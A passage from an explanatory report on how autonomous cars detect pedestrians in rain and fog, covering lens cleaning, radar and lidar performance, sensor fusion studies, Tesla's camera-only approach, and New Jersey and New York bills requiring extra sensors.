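Adaptation recovered a third of UniAD's loss in fog on both measures, and about a fifth in snow. Averaged over all six systems, it reversed 58% of the increase in position error in fog and 26% in snow. For collisions, it reversed 23% of the increase in fog and 20% in snow. The 58% somewhat overstates the benefit, because one system's error was 0.63 m in clear weather and 0.64 m in fog, so an improvement of about 1 cm counted as a recovery of 91%.

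Adaptation took 20 milliseconds per frame on average, and 47 milliseconds for UniAD, on a data-centre processor that is probably faster than a car's. At the end of each recorded scene, the software discarded what it had learned, so the main tests do not show whether it would stay stable through an hour of bad weather.

A more basic problem is that a human drove the car in the recordings. When the network's earlier prediction differed from the car's actual position, the correction came from an attentive driver who could see the road without simulated fog. A car that follows its own plans would mostly end up where it had predicted, even if the plan was bad, so the check would be much less informative. Fang and colleagues describe one closed-loop simulation in which UniAD without adaptation collided with a car that was cutting in, but finished the route with adaptation. That is encouraging,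 but a single run could easily have turned out differently by chance.

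## Keeping cameras clear and adding radar or lidar

Retraining and rain removal both depend on what the camera recorded. If a drop on the lens hides a pedestrian completely, no network can recover that person from the frame.

Suppose a pedestrian covers 25 by 7 pixels and is 40 brightness levels darker than the road. If a drop bends the light so that only 5% of what reaches those pixels comes from the right direction, the difference shrinks to 2 levels. If each pixel has random noise of about 3 levels, averaging over the 175 pixels reduces the noise to 3 ÷ √175, or 0.23 levels, so the pedestrian is still a measurable blur that a network might learn to use. If only 0.5% of the light comes from the right direction, the difference is 0.2 levels, about the same as the noise, and training will not help.

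When a raindrop blocks part of a camera's view, tracking software can use earlier frames to predict the path of a pedestrian it has already detected. But it has no record of a pedestrian who steps off the kerb after the drop lands, so the car needs clean glass or another kind of sensor, such as radar or lidar, to detect them.

### Wipers, washers and camera placement

Cameras behind the windshield are the easiest to keep clear. On a Tesla, the wiper and washer both reach the small patch of glass these cameras look through, while most of the other cameras are exposed, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla’s New Camera Cleaning Feature and the Future of Cleaning Robotaxis*.

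A wiper blade crossing in front of the camera can make a car lose track of lane markings, says Josh Van Wynsberghe, an engineer at AAA, in Grant (2022), *Seeing in the rain*. The interruption should be short. A blade moving at 1 m/s across a patch 6 cm wide disturbs the view for 60 milliseconds, or about two frames at 30 frames per second, and tracking software can usually keep track of the lane through a gap that short.

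A side or rear camera can sit under a small hood or in a recess, where fewer drops reach it, but the hood may block part of a wide view. Mounting the camera higher on the bodywork keeps it out of the worst spray.

Washers that squirt fluid at the lens work well against mud and insects, which stay off once removed, but in steady rain new drops keep arriving. If a lens cover 2 cm across meets rain at 10 mm/h and every drop is 2 mm wide, a drop lands about every five seconds. A washer that fires once a minute would let about a dozen drops land between bursts. Firing every five seconds, at 10 ml a burst, would empty a three-litre tank in 25 minutes for a single camera.

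Tesla has put camera washers on at least some of its robotaxis. Carscoops and the Tesla news site Teslarati report washers for the side and rear cameras on the Model Y cars in Tesla's Austin robotaxi service. Teslarati adds that an ordinary Model Y has a washer only for the front camera, so owners clean the others by hand. A video from Tesla's Texas factory, described in Tesla North's *Tesla Cybercab Camera Washers Caught in Action at Giga Texas* (2026), shows fluid spraying over the side, door-pillar and rear cameras of Cybercabs. These sightings by enthusiasts and the motoring press are good evidence that the washers exist, but they include no measurements of how clear the cameras' view is in rain with the washers fitted.

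### Coatings and vibration

A water-repellent coating helps drops roll off, while a water-attracting one spreads them into a film. Neither keeps the glass dry.

Small drops are the hardest to remove. A drop's weight grows with the cube of its diameter and the force of moving air on it grows roughly with the square, but the force holding its edge to the glass grows only in proportion to the diameter. A drop half as wide therefore has an eighth of the weight and about a quarter of the air force, but half the holding force. The air force also grows with the square of the air speed, so a repellent coating should work much better on a motorway than in a traffic jam. Pao and colleagues used an uncoated sheet in their wind-driven rain experiment, so their results can't show how much a coating would have helped.

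Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) review ways to keep rain off cameras in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*. They judge that coated lenses reduce the immediate effect of rain but do not protect a camera in continuous use, and that water-repellent sprays need frequent reapplication. An ultrasonic cleaner from Texas Instruments vibrates the lens to shake off drops, but it serves only one camera, needs its own electronics and costs over €100, though that is the price of an evaluation kit and a mass-produced part might be much cheaper. The team was also making the case for its own air pressure system.

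### The air-pressure study

That device blows air across the lens. Sabry and colleagues, at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, connected an electric blower to their research car's power supply and ran half-inch tubing from it to the cameras. Y-shaped connectors can split the flow between several cameras. A flat nozzle at the end of each branch blows a curtain of air over the lens, breaking up and dispersing drops as they land. The parts cost less than €100 in total.

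They tested it on the centre camera only, in rain under dense cloud in December. They recorded 100 seconds in each condition and measured the share of frames in which YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector, found a pedestrian who was in view.

| Condition | Frames with the pedestrian detected |
|---|---|
| No rain | 100% |
| Rain, no air | 8.3% |
| Rain, with air | 41.6% |

The air recovered 36% of the loss, but the detector still missed the pedestrian in more than half the frames. The gain could still matter a great deal to tracking software that needs three detections in a row. If each frame were independent, a run of three would take 22 frames on average with the air and about 1,900 without it, or 0.7 seconds compared with about a minute at 30 frames per second. These times are only a rough guide, because a drop stays in place and causes misses to cluster.

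The study is a promising demonstration but uses very little data. Sabry and colleagues do not report the rain rate or the car's speed, and the rain may have changed between the two recordings. A larger detector might have lost less performance in the first place.

It is also unclear how many cameras one blower could serve. The blower is rated at 12 m³ of air per minute, but the air would have to move at more than four times the speed of sound to get that much through half-inch tubing, so the actual flow must have been far lower. Splitting that flow among several cameras would leave less air for each lens. The team plans to improve the airflow and test in more kinds of weather.

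### Radar, lidar and thermal cameras in rain

Cleaning the lens doesn't remove the haze and streaks that rain creates between the car and a pedestrian. To detect the pedestrian through them, the car needs a sensor that rain affects differently.

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 mm long, longer than most raindrops are wide, so rain weakens them much less than it weakens light. A given drop in power also shortens radar's range less, because the waves spread out on the way to the target and again on the way back, and the echo therefore weakens with the fourth power of distance. If rain halves the echo's power, the range falls by only 16%.

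Radar's main weakness is coarse detail. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For a 10 cm antenna that is 0.04 radians, which spans 3.2 m at a distance of 80 m, so a pedestrian beside a parked van may merge with it into a single echo. At the same distance, one pixel of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels spans 8 cm. Radar also picks up unwanted echoes from objects such as guard rails, manhole covers and bridges, and water on the radar's cover weakens the signal.

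Lidar resolves much finer detail but uses light, which has to cross the rain twice. For a target large enough to catch the whole beam, the strength of the echo is proportional to

exp(−2 · k · d) ÷ d²

where d is the distance and k is the rate at which rain removes light. The haze formula given earlier puts k at 0.0043 per metre for rain of 50 mm/h. A lidar that can just detect a target at 100 m in dry air would then reach about 73 m.

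Valentina Donzella, whose group at the University of Warwick tested lidar in simulated rain, described a harsher effect to Grant: in heavier rain, a lidar with a range of 100 m would detect only objects close to it. Drops also reflect pulses back, so the lidar registers objects that do not exist. Grant's article gives no rain rates, so her description is hard to compare with the 73 m figure.

Mark Sandoval of the lidar maker Ouster claims in the same article that water on the sensor does not obscure lidar's signal. That does not hold for all lidar, since some readings fell to zero in the experiment by Pao and colleagues. Their lidar measured a single point, and one with a wider aperture may be less affected by water.

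Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they can detect a pedestrian in complete darkness. But rain cools a pedestrian's coat towards the temperature of the street, and water on the lens absorbs infrared light. Phil Magney of the testing company VSI Labs notes that neither thermal cameras nor lidar can sit behind a UV-protected windshield, so the wipers don't clean them. Adding either sensor therefore means more exposed glass to keep clear.

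### Combining radar with lidar or cameras

Two sensors help most when they miss different objects. A camera that misses 40% of road users in rain and a radar that misses 20% would miss the same road user only 8% of the time if their errors were independent. The errors usually aren't independent, because some road users, such as distant pedestrians, are hard for both sensors to detect.

Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, tested several sensor combinations in a simulation where up to five nearby cars shared their sensor data. They trained the detectors only in clear weather, then tested them in rain of 12 and 40 mm/h and in fog. The simulator degraded the camera images, and a physical model of scattering weakened the lidar's pulses and added false returns.

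The table gives AP50 in light traffic, in percent. The versions with radar also use the team's method for emphasising moving objects.

| Weather | Lidar and camera | Radar and camera | Lidar only | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 67.4 | 64.8 | 69.5 | 74.8 |
| Rain, 12 mm/h | 64.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 73.8 |
| Rain, 40 mm/h | 65.3 | 63.9 | 63.5 | 75.2 |
| Fog | 33.0 | 65.1 | 36.0 | 64.9 |
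| Fog and rain | 28.1 | 65.0 | 33.6 | 63.1 |

The large differences between sensor setups are in fog. In rain at 40 mm/h, lidar with a camera lost 2.1 points and still outscored radar with a camera. Lidar alone lost 6 points, and adding radar removed that loss. In dense traffic at the same rain rate, lidar alone lost 7.6 points and lidar with radar lost 2.0.

Yazgan's team did not degrade the radar data, because it found no validated model of how weather affects radar and earlier studies had reported negligible effects. The scores with radar therefore stayed steady partly because the team assumed that weather would barely affect it. No detector in the comparison used cameras alone, so the results can't show what a camera-only car would gain from radar. The comparison also had no detector that combined cameras, radar and lidar.

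The method for emphasising moving objects uses the Doppler effect, which lets radar measure how fast an object approaches or recedes. Correcting for the car's own speed shows whether the object itself is moving. If the car travels at 20 m/s and the gap to a vehicle straight ahead closes at 20 m/s, that vehicle is stationary. If the gap closes at 8 m/s, the vehicle is moving at 12 m/s in the same direction as the car. The network then gives extra weight to the places where something is moving. A pedestrian crossing at a right angle to the radar's line of sight has almost no speed along that line, so the method may give no extra weight to someone stepping into the road.

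The team also tried single-vehicle versions on MAN TruckScenes, a dataset of real recordings made with trucks. The team trained these versions on clear and overcast scenes and counted only cars.

| Detector | Clear or overcast | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 17.7 | 25.8 |
| Lidar and radar, simply combined | 17.4 | 24.5 |
| Lidar and radar, full method | 21.2 | 33.8 |

(The scores are higher in fog because all the foggy scenes were on highways, where fewer objects block one another.)

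Simply adding the radar made detection slightly worse, and only the more elaborate method improved it. This test covered fog, not rain. K-Radar, the dataset described earlier with real rain, sleet and snow, would suit a direct comparison if the team trained the same network with and without each sensor and reported the results for rain separately.

### The dispute over camera-only systems

Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and later turned it off by software update in cars that already had it, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network are the way to a general solution. Leaving out the other sensors is also cheaper.

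The fact that people drive by sight is a good argument that it is possible, but weaker evidence that current software can do it in rain. A driver looks through a wiped windshield and can lean to see around a drop, while a side camera can do neither. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that human brains are more powerful because people understand what they see, as DeMattia reports in *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech*. People also crash in rain, so a car that matched their eyesight would share some of their failures, and radar might prevent a few of those.

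Musk's claim about noise is plausible for a car that combines its sensors badly. Suppose the camera estimates another vehicle's lateral position with a typical error of 1 m, and the radar with an error of 4 m. If the errors are independent, a plain average has an error of 2.1 m, about twice the camera's. Weighting each sensor by the inverse of its squared error reduces this to 0.97 m, so the radar helps, but only slightly.

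If rain raises the camera's error to 6 m, the right weights give an error of 3.3 m, but the dry-weather weights give 5.7 m. Radar that adds almost nothing on a clear day can therefore be valuable in a storm, as long as the software accounts for how poor the camera's view is. The TruckScenes result is consistent with both sides of the dispute, since radar hurt performance when the team simply added it and helped when they used it more carefully. Musk's post gives no figures, and an average over all of Tesla's driving would mostly reflect dry weather.

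Tesla's critics and supporters also disagree about what to do when sensors conflict. Musk has said that conflicting data can make a system work worse, according to El Balad's *أزمة جديدة .. تسلا تواجه مشروع قانون في نيوجيرسي*, an Arabic summary of a report in The Verge. Suppose the radar reports a stationary object ahead, the camera reports nothing, and 30% of such radar reports are real. If the camera misses 2% of real objects and never invents one, the chance that the object is real is

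0.3 × 0.02 ÷ (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7) = 0.8%

When rain makes the camera miss 60% of objects, the same formula gives 20%. It would be reckless to ignore the conflict between sensors in this case, although braking hard would be a mistake in the first. A camera-only car avoids such conflicts, but it has no other sensor to signal that something may be there. A car with a second sensor still has to detect how degraded its camera view is.

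The critics mainly argue that a car needs an independent measurement when its cameras produce poor images. The physics supports this for radar and, less strongly, for lidar, which rain also impairs. In AAA's spray test, warning distances barely changed, possibly because the cars' radar was dry and working. But radar is weakest on pedestrians and can't detect lane paint. Donzella said in 2022 that even combined sensors could not properly support a driver in heavy rain, and recommended slowing down as well.

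Waymo, Zoox and Nuro all use several kinds of sensor. Their choice reflects their engineers' judgement but doesn't show how many crashes the extra sensors prevent. NHTSA has asked for the data behind Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document, which may come closer to measuring that.

The evidence lacks a comparison, on public roads, of near-collisions per kilometre at each rain rate in the same cars with and without the extra sensors. Comparing Waymo with Tesla can't isolate the sensors' effect, because the companies also differ in their software, maps, speeds and cities. To make this comparison, a company could fit radar to a supervised fleet and have the software ignore it on randomly chosen days. Tesla's update was a rough version of this experiment, since the same cars drove in rain before and after losing their radar. But researchers would need to separate the effect of losing radar from that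 of changes to the camera software.

### Bills that would require more sensors

Two state bills would decide by law whether driverless cars need sensors besides cameras. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would create a three-year pilot programme. Each car would need a camera system "and two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, so that the car can avoid them while coming to a safe stop. The bill applies only to Level 4 and 5 vehicles, so it would not affect FSD when used as driver assistance.

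Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) points out that the requirement would effectively ban Tesla's Robotaxi service. Popa (2026), in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*, describes it as a demand for lidar, but the bill's text mentions neither lidar nor radar. It also sets no detection distance or rain rate, so a car could carry the required sensors and still perform poorly in a downpour. A separate clause would have the state's transportation commissioner write guidelines that ban driverless operation in "extreme weather", which the bill does not define.

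Senator Andrew Zwicker, a physicist and the main sponsor of New Jersey bill S. 1677, says he is not against Tesla but doubts there is enough evidence to rely on a single type of sensor. In *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, Tesla says the bill "specifically bans Tesla" and calls for technology-neutral rules based on outcomes. That principle is reasonable, but the page includes no results from rain or any other weather.

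The bill has not become law. It was still with the Senate's budget committee when Nowell wrote *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types*. An Assembly committee sent a companion bill to its own appropriations committee on 1 June, according to LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026).

New York State Senate bill S10473 includes a similar requirement in its definition of a fully autonomous vehicle. The bill would allow driverless operation only in Albany and Rensselaer counties and would expire on 1 July 2028.

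Federal rules may take a different approach. The US Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy creates no binding duties but announces early work on performance standards for automated driving, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Such a standard could require a car to detect a pedestrian from a set distance at a set rain rate, and to stop safely with its cameras covered. A camera-only car could take the detection test on the same terms as a car with radar or lidar, but it would have great difficulty stopping safely with its cameras covered.
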